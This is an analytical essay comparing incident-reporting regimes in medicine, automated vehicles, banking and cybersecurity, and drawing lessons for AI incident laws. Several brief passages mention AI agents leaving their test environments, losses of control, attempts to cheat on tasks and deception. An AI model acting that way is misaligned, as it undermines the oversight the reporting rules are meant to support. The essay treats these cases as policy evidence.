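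The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old data. This restored the counts, but the summary lines don't record what the surgeon saw or what happened to the patient afterwards. Publication also came too late for some people, and Colligan Law describes a trial at which none of this information was available.

The FDA still accepts summaries of some malfunctions, but since 2018 these summaries have gone into the public database. Deaths and serious injuries need individual reports. The FDA also grants other exemptions, and its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* explains how to recognise reports filed under them.

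Letting AI developers report near misses periodically and in aggregate is still a good idea. Given this history, though, the summaries should at least state how many events of each kind occurred, and developers should keep the individual records. If a regulator publishes only the individual reports, it should state prominently how many other reports it holds.

### Why people don't report

Most of the evidence on causes comes from surveys that ask health professionals why they do not report drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) and *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) review these surveys. The percentages below are the share of studies that mention a cause, not the share of clinicians.

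| Cause | García-Abeijon and colleagues (65 studies) | Ishaqui and colleagues (44 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what or how to report | 86% | 100% |
| Workload | 85% (together with forgetfulness and lack of interest) | 48% |
| Fear of blame or legal trouble | 29% (legal fears only) | 68% |
| Doubt that the drug caused the reaction | 34% | 2% |
| No feedback after a report | 9% | 41% |

The reviews agree that ignorance of the rules is the most common explanation but disagree about nearly everything else. Much of the disagreement is probably about how to label the causes. Ishaqui and colleagues count a lack of confidence in recognising drug reactions as a gap in knowledge, which would include much of what García-Abeijon and colleagues count as doubt about whether a drug caused the reaction. In the surveys that measured such doubt, about a third of respondents on average said it affected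 their reporting.

All these answers may be unreliable, since it is easier to write "I was too busy" on a questionnaire than "I was afraid of being sued". The hospital studies started from actual events, but HHS OIG asked administrators why their staff had not reported them. The administrators' most common specific reasons were that staff had seen no error or had regarded the harm as an expected side effect, but each covered only 12% of all the harms. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually did report, and for these the administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. Fear of blame is not among the reasons listed, but administrators may not hear about it from their staff.

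The hospital study is better evidence on what happens after a report. Of the 40 harms that staff reported in 2008, 28 led to an investigation and five to a change of policy. A nurse who files several reports and sees nothing change has less reason to file another, though the hospitals may have been right not to change policy after every harm.

Training helps, though García-Abeijon and colleagues note that the effect fades and that little has changed since their previous review in 2009. Problems with definitions have also persisted. HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events in 2012, and in 2025 it recommended that federal agencies align their definitions of harm. Its website still lists the second recommendation as unimplemented. Protection from penalties addresses fear, but it would not help a nurse who did not realise that an infection was reportable.

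### Problems that incomplete reports still revealed

A reporting system that misses nine events in ten can still reveal a new danger. In 1998 the United States approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach infection in babies. By July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of babies whose bowel had folded in on itself after a dose. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine that month. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. Fifteen reports were enough because the condition is distinctive and appeared soon after vaccination. Officials also knew to look for it because a few cases had occurred in the trials.

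Compulsory reports from manufacturers have also worked, though slowly. In 2008 the FDA warned doctors about surgical mesh implanted through the vagina, after receiving more than 1,000 reports of complications from nine manufacturers over three years. It did not stop sales of the mesh for repairing prolapsed organs until 2019. The FDA already had those reports in 2008, so the delay after that had little to do with missing reports.

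Actively looking for drug reactions is more thorough than relying on voluntary reports. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* compares voluntary reports with a study that did this in hospital emergency departments. It concludes that voluntary reports remain indispensable for spotting risks quickly, and that high costs prevent wider use of active studies.

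These successes suggest that a reporting system can be useful even when many incidents go unreported. Increases in familiar harms are harder to detect. An unusual condition in a healthy baby stands out, but a catheter infection in an elderly patient does not, so an extra infection per hundred patients could go unnoticed for years. AI developers may face the same problem if a chatbot slightly worsens a common condition such as depression.

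### What applies to AI developers

The device study is the clearest warning for AI law because about one report in six was late even though the 30-day rule was old, the duty was unambiguous and the companies had compliance staff. Everhart and colleagues suggest regularly publishing the names of the worst offenders and having the FDA use its existing enforcement powers, which range from seizing products to criminal prosecution.

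An AI authority might not be able to tell that a report was late. California's form has a field for the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it, although the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. New York and Illinois have the same gap. Adding the discovery date would fix this, and an auditor could check that date against the company's internal messages.

Authorities should also not treat the number of reports as the number of incidents. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medical Device Reporting and Investigation* notes that the many reports about dental implants do not show that implants cause a disproportionate share of harm. In Europe, reports of drug reactions rose after the law changed in 2012, and the German study attributes the rise mainly to non-serious reactions reported by people outside the health professions. Similarly, an AI developer may file more reports than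 another only because it looks harder for incidents.

Reports that do arrive may contain too little information to be useful. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 FDA reports about devices that use AI and found so many empty fields that the devices' safety was difficult to study quantitatively. The state AI laws require less information than the FDA does.

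Other parts of the medical experience apply poorly to AI. A company that can afford to train a frontier model has less excuse than an overworked nurse for failing to report on time. Developers can also search complete transcripts of what their agents did, whereas a doctor reviewing a patient's file often cannot separate the effects of treatment from those of the illness. Developers lose that advantage when a user is harmed at home, where the cause is at least as uncertain as it is for drugs.

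The biggest difference is the number of companies. With 3,028 manufacturers, researchers can identify the few that are unusually late, and with millions of reports they can calculate a meaningful rate. Among six AI developers, finding that three accounted for half the late reports would mean very little. But an authority supervising so few companies could require each one to state every month, over a named executive's signature, what incidents it had found or that it had found none. This would be laborious for the FDA. A developer that sent nothing would then clearly be breaking the rule, and the executive would have a reason to ask the engineers before signing.

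## Crash reports from automated vehicles

From 2021 to 2025, American car companies had to file a monthly statement about crashes involving their automated vehicles, even if they had none to report. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has since dropped the monthly statement but kept the order that required it, Standing General Order 2021-01. The order is probably the longest-running national duty to report incidents involving AI systems.

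### The order and its 2025 amendment

NHTSA issued the order in June 2021 under its existing power to demand reports. The order binds only the companies it names, currently 106 manufacturers, software developers and fleet operators. It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human watches the road.

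A crash on a public road can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The company doesn't have to decide whether the system caused the crash.

| Event | Rule before 16 June 2025 | Rule since |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user hit | 1 day, with an update within 10 days | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment | 5 days | 5 days |
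| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no longer a trigger for driver assistance |
| Any other crash involving automated driving | Monthly report | Monthly report, unless another vehicle hit the automated one and damage was $1,000 or less |
| No crashes that month | Statement to that effect | Nothing |

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts the reporting deadline from when a company receives "notice" of a crash. Notice means information from any source and in any form, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. This leaves much less room for delay than California's AI law, which counts from when a developer "discovers" an incident. All reports go to NHTSA, which publishes most of their contents every month. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can face a penalty of $27,874 per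 violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA narrowed the order but did not repeal it, as some people had expected it to do early in the Trump administration, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In 2026, NHTSA considered 14 public comments and rejected every proposed change to the order's scope and deadlines, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). The agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Otherwise, the order will expire in April 2028.

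### What the reports led to

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the best public count of driver-assistance incidents. Tesla reported 2,439 between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, which implies roughly 2,870 from all companies. NHTSA expects about 3,700 driver-assistance reports a year from now on and says recent filings support this estimate. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's figures, even allowing for growth. NHTSA also expects about 5,400 reports a year about automated driving.

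NHTSA uses the reports to choose which crashes to examine further. It can then inspect the vehicle, demand more information or open a defect investigation. It says the driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations but gives no count. In October 2024, for example, four reports under the order prompted NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software performed in sun glare, fog and dust. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

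Recalls are harder to trace to the order. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo after 22 reports of incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. A year later Waymo recalled 1,212 cars to correct the fault behind those collisions. The order probably helped, since few people would complain to a regulator about a minor collision with a gate. But NHTSA also reads police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, so it is rarely possible to show that a recall depended on the order.

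Companies did not have to report some of the failures that worried regulators most in 2026. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed, and that it faced scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anything is not a crash, so the order does not require a report. NHTSA declined to add near misses to the order because doing so would increase the reporting burden.

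### Why the counts mislead

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Companies also report only the crashes they know about, and only some cars transmit crash data automatically. The following example uses invented numbers to show how these two gaps can combine.

| | Company A (cars transmit data) | Company B (cars do not) |
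|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 100 million | 20 million |
| Reportable crashes that happened | 100 | 40 |
| Crashes the company learned of and reported | 95 | 8 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.95 | 0.4 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 1 | 2 |

Company A files about twelve times as many crash reports as Company B. Per mile driven, it still files more than twice as many, although B's cars crash twice as often. Mileage figures alone would therefore not make the reports comparable.

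Tesla seems to report more incidents than Ford partly because its cars send it more crash data. Ford reported 35 incidents in the period in which Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla listed data sent automatically by the car as its source for 83% of its reports, while Ford did so for at most two of its 35. Ford's cars did send data to the company, but not whether an airbag had gone off. The NTSB thinks differences between the systems may explain part of the gap, but that its size suggests another cause. The order doesn't collect mileage, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap reflects how far each company's cars drove with the system on.

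The NTSB investigated two crashes in early 2024 in which Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary cars, killing three people. Ford learned of the first nearly two weeks later, from a post on an online forum, and of the second after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted the company. Neither delay put Ford in breach of the order, because the reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer receives notice of a crash. The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with driver assistance to notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* goes further, proposing that any manufacturer with the technical means to monitor its vehicles be required to find and report incidents, but NHTSA kept its definition of notice.

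The robotaxi data, by contrast, include too many trivial events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tried to use them to compare driverless cars with human drivers. IIHS (2026) had to discard a quarter of the unique records because the incident was not on a public road, a human was driving or there had been no crash. It then set aside 78% of the remaining crashes as less severe than those people normally report to the police, which left about one in six of the unique records. The 2025 damage threshold should filter out some of the minor crashes, though IIHS isn't sure that it matches what human drivers report.

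### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then began pulling over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise sent NHTSA its first report the next day, within the one-day deadline then in force. The report described the collision but left out that the car had then dragged the woman while trying to pull over. The dragging was the most important fact for a safety regulator because it came from a software failure that could happen again, whereas a human driver might also have failed to avoid a woman thrown in front of the car.

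Cruise had video of the whole event. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, found that staff had tried to play the video to officials over poor internet connections and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, obtained the full video on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behave after a collision.

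The penalties came later and were small. Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities regulator, which licenses robotaxi services, had already fined Cruise $112,500. The suspension damaged the company far more than these penalties did. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition as its reasons.

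Cruise's first report was on time but incomplete, so a regulator checking only the deadline would have found no problem. Punctuality does matter, and in August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting crashes months after they happened, which Tesla blamed on a fault in its data collection. But a regulator can identify a late report from its dates, if they are correct, whereas detecting an omission requires another source of evidence.

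AI developers could leave out just as much. California's form calls for "a short and plain statement" of the incident, so a developer could truthfully write that an agent had left its test environment and omit what the agent did next. The EU Code makes that harder by requiring the chain of events, but a company can still leave an event out.

Several people asked NHTSA to require independent verification of crash reports. NHTSA refused, partly because verification would delay the reports and the order is meant to capture events while the evidence is fresh. This is a good reason not to verify a report before the company files it, but it doesn't rule out checking a sample afterwards against the original video and vehicle data.

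### Burden and confidentiality

NHTSA had several reasons for relaxing the order in 2025. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet NHTSA often did not follow up for several days, as it acknowledges in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Companies usually telephoned or wrote straight away about the worst crashes anyway. Duplicate crash reports added little and sometimes confused investigators. NHTSA also had a commercial aim. Its chief counsel said the changes would let manufacturers develop faster and "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

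Most of these reasons are sound, and the first is a useful warning to AI legislators, since a deadline shorter than the authority's own response time achieves little. The argument based on voluntary calls is weaker, because Cruise contacted officials within a day of its crash and they still did not get a full account of it.

NHTSA estimates that complying with the amended order takes the industry 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million, or around $22,000 for each of 110 companies on average. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers, calls the estimate far too low because it counts only the reports that companies file. Companies must also examine every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. To indicate the volume, the Alliance says that NHTSA received an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage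 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate, older rule, though not all of them involved cars with driver assistance. NHTSA replied that its figures are averages and that many reports are simple, but this doesn't really address the time spent on crashes that turn out not to qualify.

The Alliance also wanted to remove driver assistance from the order because a human remains responsible for driving and about half of new cars now offer the technology. NHTSA refused because it finds those reports useful. The Alliance asked NHTSA to shorten the window before a crash from 30 seconds to five, in line with international rules. NHTSA kept 30 to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers confused about which is in control. The Alliance's fairest complaint is that nobody has weighed the cost of the order against its safety benefit. NHTSA could start by publishing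 how many investigations and recalls began with a report.

Manufacturers may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The complaints about this in 2026 came mainly from people who wanted more disclosure. Consumer Reports thinks the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret, and IIHS objects that companies can redact an entire account and even the name of the road. NHTSA answered that federal law forbids it to release valid trade secrets, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing companies' confidentiality claims.

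### What carries over to general-purpose AI

The most useful feature to copy is a reporting trigger that doesn't depend on what caused the incident. NHTSA defined a crash broadly so that companies would have few "subjective judgment calls" to make. An equivalent rule for AI agents would require companies to report certain damage to a computer system whenever an agent had been operating on that system shortly beforehand. An engineer could check this from logs within hours, whereas the state AI laws require a judgment about whether an agent's deception demonstrates increased catastrophic risk.

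A trigger based on timing alone works badly for chatbots, because so many people use them that it would produce many reports of unrelated deaths. The trigger would also have to depend partly on what the chatbot said, which brings back the difficulty of proving what caused the harm.

A crash also leaves evidence outside the company, usually a damaged car and often a police report or an insurance claim, which NHTSA can compare with the company's account. An agent that misbehaves inside a developer's network may leave evidence only in the developer's logs. Wei and Heim suggest collecting reports from more parties, which would help with harm to users and customers, but an authority would need access to the logs for incidents inside the laboratory.

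AI legislators could easily avoid the order's most obvious defect by requiring developers to report usage along with incidents. Ten of the British AI Security Institute's 122 test runs went out of bounds, which is better evidence of how often agents misbehave than OpenAI's 80 losses of control, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many runs those came from. Developers already measure usage to bill their customers. Choosing the unit is harder, since an hour of an agent working unsupervised on the open internet carries more risk than an hour of answering questions. Authorities would also need to know how closely each developer monitors its agents. Otherwise, the developer that monitors most carefully will look the most dangerous, as Company A did.

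## Too many reports: evidence from cybersecurity and banking

The insurance researchers who tried to compare robotaxis with human drivers could use only about one in six of the crash records. They had time to sort the records, but an authority in an emergency may not. The volumes are far larger in American finance. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, received 4.8 million reports of suspicious activity and 21.5 million of large cash transactions from banks, casinos and other financial businesses in the year to September 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

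### How a flood hides a grave report

Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials can read 1,000 reports a year properly and choose at random which to read. The government then lowers the reporting threshold twice.

| Reports filed | Grave cases among them | Chance that officials read a given report | Grave cases they read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 100% | 30 |
| 5,000 | 45 | 20% | 9 |
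| 20,000 | 50 | 5% | 2 or 3 |

The lower thresholds bring in 20 more grave cases, but officials read about 27 fewer because grave cases fall from 3% to 0.25% of all reports. If the share had stayed at 3%, officials would still have read 30 grave cases a year, although any given grave case would probably have gone unread.

Real authorities don't choose which reports to read at random, and sorting helps a great deal. Suppose a quick screen flags 90% of the grave reports and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. With 20,000 filings, officials would then read about 43 of the 50 grave reports. If the screen flagged only 60% of the grave reports and 20% of the others, they would read about seven. A large volume is therefore manageable if the reports contain enough information to sort them by. California's form, which asks for a "short and plain statement", provides very little.

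A fixed threshold can also become too low over time. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold the Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculates that the equivalent in 2023 was about $72,880, and that using that threshold would have cut these reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4% of the cash reports in FinCEN's search portal between 2014 and 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). Some agencies also read the reports in their own systems, so the true share is probably higher. The computing thresholds in AI laws may also become too low, because training a model with 10^26 operations gets cheaper every year and more companies will be able to afford it.

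### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Heavy fines for failing to report can also lead to too many reports. The economist Előd Takáts explained how in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006, published in a law and economics journal in 2011), using a model of a single bank transfer that may or may not be money laundering.

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right more often than not.
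2. It decides whether to report the transfer.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The result depends mostly on several assumptions. The bank can report that it suspects a transfer, but not how strongly. It is never certain that a transfer is innocent. It pays no fine for reporting an honest customer, and nobody can check afterwards what it knew at the time.

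Suppose one transfer in ten is laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. (The first figure is far too high, but it keeps the sums simple.) A bank that reports only transfers with a high signal reports 18% of all transfers, and half of those are laundering. About 1.2% of the transfers it doesn't report are laundering. If it reports everything, a reported transfer is no more likely to be laundering than any other, so the reports are useless.

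Now suppose that monitoring a transfer costs the bank $100, filing a report costs another $100, and the government uncovers 5% of unreported laundering. After a low signal, not reporting costs the bank on average 1.2% of 5% of the fine, which exceeds the $100 cost of a report once the fine passes about $164,000.

| Fine for not reporting | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering |
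|---|---|---|
| Below about $26,000 | Neither monitors nor reports | No reports |
| About $26,000 to $164,000 | Monitors, and reports only high signals | 50% |
| Above about $164,000 | Reports every transfer | 10% |

The table holds the government's effort fixed, but in the full model the government chooses how much to investigate. This leads to Takáts's oddest conclusion, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government investigates more when the crime is more harmful, so a bank that doesn't report it is more likely to be caught. If the government uncovered 10% of unreported laundering instead of 5%, both limits in the table would halve.

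Cheap reporting is also a problem. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of about $16,000, but monitoring would not be worthwhile until the fine reached nearly $23,000, so no fine would produce selective reports. To fix this, Takáts proposes charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole. He also suggests lower fines and a fine-free period for banks that report well.

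Takáts's evidence is suggestive but thin. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained about "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. This fits the model, but prosecutors had other priorities after September 2001, and they may have charged launderers with different crimes. Takáts also has to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed roughly constant.

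Better data from Italy partly support the opposite conclusion. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential records to compare banks' filings before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authority followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to poor-quality reports. This doesn't refute Takáts, whose argument concerns fines and assumes that nobody can check what the bank knew. Inspectors can partly check this by examining how a bank decides what to report. Banks seem to file better reports when they are pressed to monitor well than when they are pressed only to avoid missing anything.

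### What officials do with 4.8 million reports

Fines have grown greatly since Takáts wrote. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, in just three cases. Reports of suspicious activity keep rising, from 4.3 million in 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025. Banks generally have 30 days to file, longer than any AI law allows, so large numbers of reports can evidently occur without short deadlines.

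Investigators usually start with a suspect and then search these reports for the name, so most of the reports do not work as alarms. Of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened in 2025, only 11.7% began with a report from a financial business, but 88.6% involved a main subject who appeared in at least one. Users at 464 agencies can search the reports, and together with automated systems they ran almost 64 million searches in 2025. This helps explain the low figure for cash reports, since an archive can be useful even if nobody opens most of it. But FinCEN has an incentive to present its data as valuable, and a person who handles a lot of cash will appear in the archive whether or not the reports help solve a crime.

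An archive of AI incidents would be harder to search because investigators often have no suspect's name to start from. They would need to search by model, software flaw or type of behaviour, so reports would have to record these in a standard way.

FinCEN runs a separate and much smaller channel for urgent cases. Its Rapid Response Program tries to freeze stolen money before thieves can move it on, and it took 392 referrals in 2025. Victims had lost $362.6 million in these cases. Foreign partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million of the frozen money went back to victims that year. These results are some of the best available evidence that fast reporting can be worthwhile. The program works because the recipient can take a specific action in response to a report, and because 392 cases are few enough to handle one by one.

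In guidance issued with four banking regulators, FinCEN (2025) tried to reduce the number of low-value reports that American banks file. John Hurley, the Treasury official responsible, said reports should not be "overwhelming the system with noise". Banks had often written up their reasons for not reporting something, which can make filing the easier choice. The guidance, as published by the credit-union regulator NCUA (2025), confirms that they need not write up these reasons. It also sets out a timetable that lets a bank cover a customer's continuing suspicious activity in one report for each 90-day period. Arnold and Llerena want a similar arrangement for frequent AI near misses.

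In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broader reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026), Treasury officials argued that the current rules too often measure success by the volume of paperwork. A House committee has also approved a bill on reporting thresholds. It is too early to tell whether any of this works, because the latest annual figures end just before the guidance came out.

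### Cybersecurity clocks and early notices

Cybersecurity rules have much shorter deadlines.

| Rule | First notice | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach of personal data | Missing details in phases, without undue delay |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month after that notice |
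| US rule for critical infrastructure (pending) | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Updates when substantial new information appears |

NIS2 requires companies to report very little in the first 24 hours, mainly whether they suspect a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The authority should also respond within 24 hours where possible. None of the AI laws sets a deadline for the authority to reply to a developer.

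The US rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, more than a year after Congress's deadline (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). In its 2024 draft, CISA estimated that some 316,000 organisations would file about 210,000 reports by 2033. It expected the scheme to cost the government $1.2 billion and industry $1.4 billion. Many commenters asked CISA to narrow the draft.

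Short deadlines seem to produce some unnecessary reports. After the EU's 72-hour rule took effect in May 2018, the British data-protection regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In a speech that September, James Dipple-Johnstone, then its deputy commissioner, said that about a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that they had nothing to report. Some organisations were reporting everything as a precaution, and others sent reports with important details missing.

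Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have had four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide that it matters to investors. Some also used the new heading for these disclosures to report incidents they had not found to be important. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, a senior official at the securities regulator, asked them to put those incidents under another heading so that investors could tell which ones companies had found important.

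Both episodes date from the first months of a new rule, when companies were still learning what it meant. Even so, the European Commission evidently thinks the EU's threshold is too low. In November 2025 it proposed requiring companies to report only breaches likely to pose a high risk to people, and giving them 96 hours to do so.

There is much less evidence on whether early notices help. Nobody seems to have measured how often a 24-hour warning led a cybersecurity authority to do something useful that it would not have done if the warning had come after 72 hours.

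### Forty-five federal duties

One incident can also generate many reports because many agencies require them. A 2023 study by the US Department of Homeland Security found that 22 agencies administered 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents (Insurance Journal, *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline 'Hodgepodge' of Cyber Reporting Rules*, 2023). Proposed requirements brought the total to 52 (the law firm Wiley, *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting*, 2023).

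The rules differed in their definitions, deadlines, contents and filing methods. The department recommended a common form and a model definition of a reportable incident, which agencies could adapt to their sectors (TechTarget). Duplicate reporting mostly burdens the company that was attacked, but once authorities start sharing reports, they also have to work out which ones describe the same incident.

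Progress has been slow. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO lists harmonising the rules among the department's difficulties in implementing the 2022 law. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the pending rule to existing ones (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). At about the same time, a GAO panel heard that a single incident at a utility can still require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026)). A new rule will also require contractors that handle sensitive government data to report breaches within 72 hours (Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). There seems to be no newer official count, but the total has more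 likely risen than fallen.

The AI laws are at an earlier stage of the same process. Three states already share a definition, so the duplication is still fairly easy to fix.

### Whether breach notices reduced identity theft

The main study of the benefits of reporting is *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). It examines state laws that require companies to tell consumers when their personal information has been lost or stolen.

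States adopted these laws at different times, California first, so the study could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just passed a law and states that had not. It used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. On average, the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. Breaches caused at most 35% of the identity thefts whose cause was known, so the laws probably reduced identity theft overall by only about 2%.

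The estimate has several weaknesses. Complaints are a poor measure of theft because many victims never complain, and a law that requires warning letters may prompt more of them to do so, which would hide part of the law's benefit. A company that improves its security because of California's law also protects its customers in Texas, which makes the two states look more alike than they should. The result was also sensitive to the data. An earlier draft, covering 2002 to 2007, found a reduction of 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

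Kesari's later study, which covers laws that also require notice to the attorney general, found more encouraging results. But *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the effectiveness of these laws as "far from settled".

Companies may have protected data better because they dreaded having to send the letters, and this would work even if most recipients threw them away. A reporting duty meant to hold companies to account can therefore still work when there are a large number of reports, but one meant to warn an authority works only if someone finds the warning in time.

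### Whether AI authorities face a flood

The American AI laws do not currently risk producing too many reports, because few companies train models above the threshold and few incidents meet the definition. Suppose each of the six developers in the White House accord had as many losses of control in a year as the 80 that California says OpenAI acknowledged, and had to report them all. That would make 480 reports, or about two per working day, which a small team could read carefully.

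Developers also have a different incentive from banks because they report on themselves, whereas a bank reports on its customers and loses little if it is wrong. A developer's report can bring bad publicity, awkward questions and perhaps a lawsuit. These are reporting costs in Takáts's terms, and they push companies towards silence. Confidentiality and safe harbours are designed to lower those costs. Combined with very large fines for failing to report, they could eventually encourage defensive filing, but AI regulation is a long way from that point.

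The EU has more reason to worry about over-reporting, because the Code of Practice requires a report for even a suspected link to a single death, and some of those links will be coincidences. Companies can be fined heavily for failing to report but not for reporting a coincidence, so a cautious company might report every death that a relative or a newspaper linked to its chatbot. So far there is no sign of this, and the Commission's known complaint is that the notices it received contained too little information.

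A duty to report near misses could greatly increase the number of reports, even with so few companies. The ten largest filers of suspicious activity reports sent about 45% of the total in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), or more than 200,000 each on average. The first pass of Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If one in a thousand of those met a loosely worded definition of a near miss, Anthropic alone would have to file about 9,200 reports, roughly as many as NHTSA expects to receive in a year about all automated and assisted driving.

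AI makes reports easier to write and to read. A developer's own models could draft thousands of reports at almost no cost, which is the situation in which Takáts found that no fine works. A company could hide one damaging incident among thousands of trivial ones without breaking any rule. But an authority could also use a model to read everything it receives, so the fixed reading capacity in the first example is no longer quite realistic. The authority would then be limited by how many people it has who can question engineers and check logs. Automated reading also makes mistakes, as Anthropic found when its agents missed an intrusion in the company's own transcripts.

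The risk of too many reports therefore depends mostly on how the duty to report near misses is drafted. A rule that required an individual report every time an agent tried to cheat on a task would overwhelm the authority. If companies instead reported totals every 90 days, on the same timetable as banks, the authority would receive about four summaries a year from each company, plus individual reports of the most serious cases.
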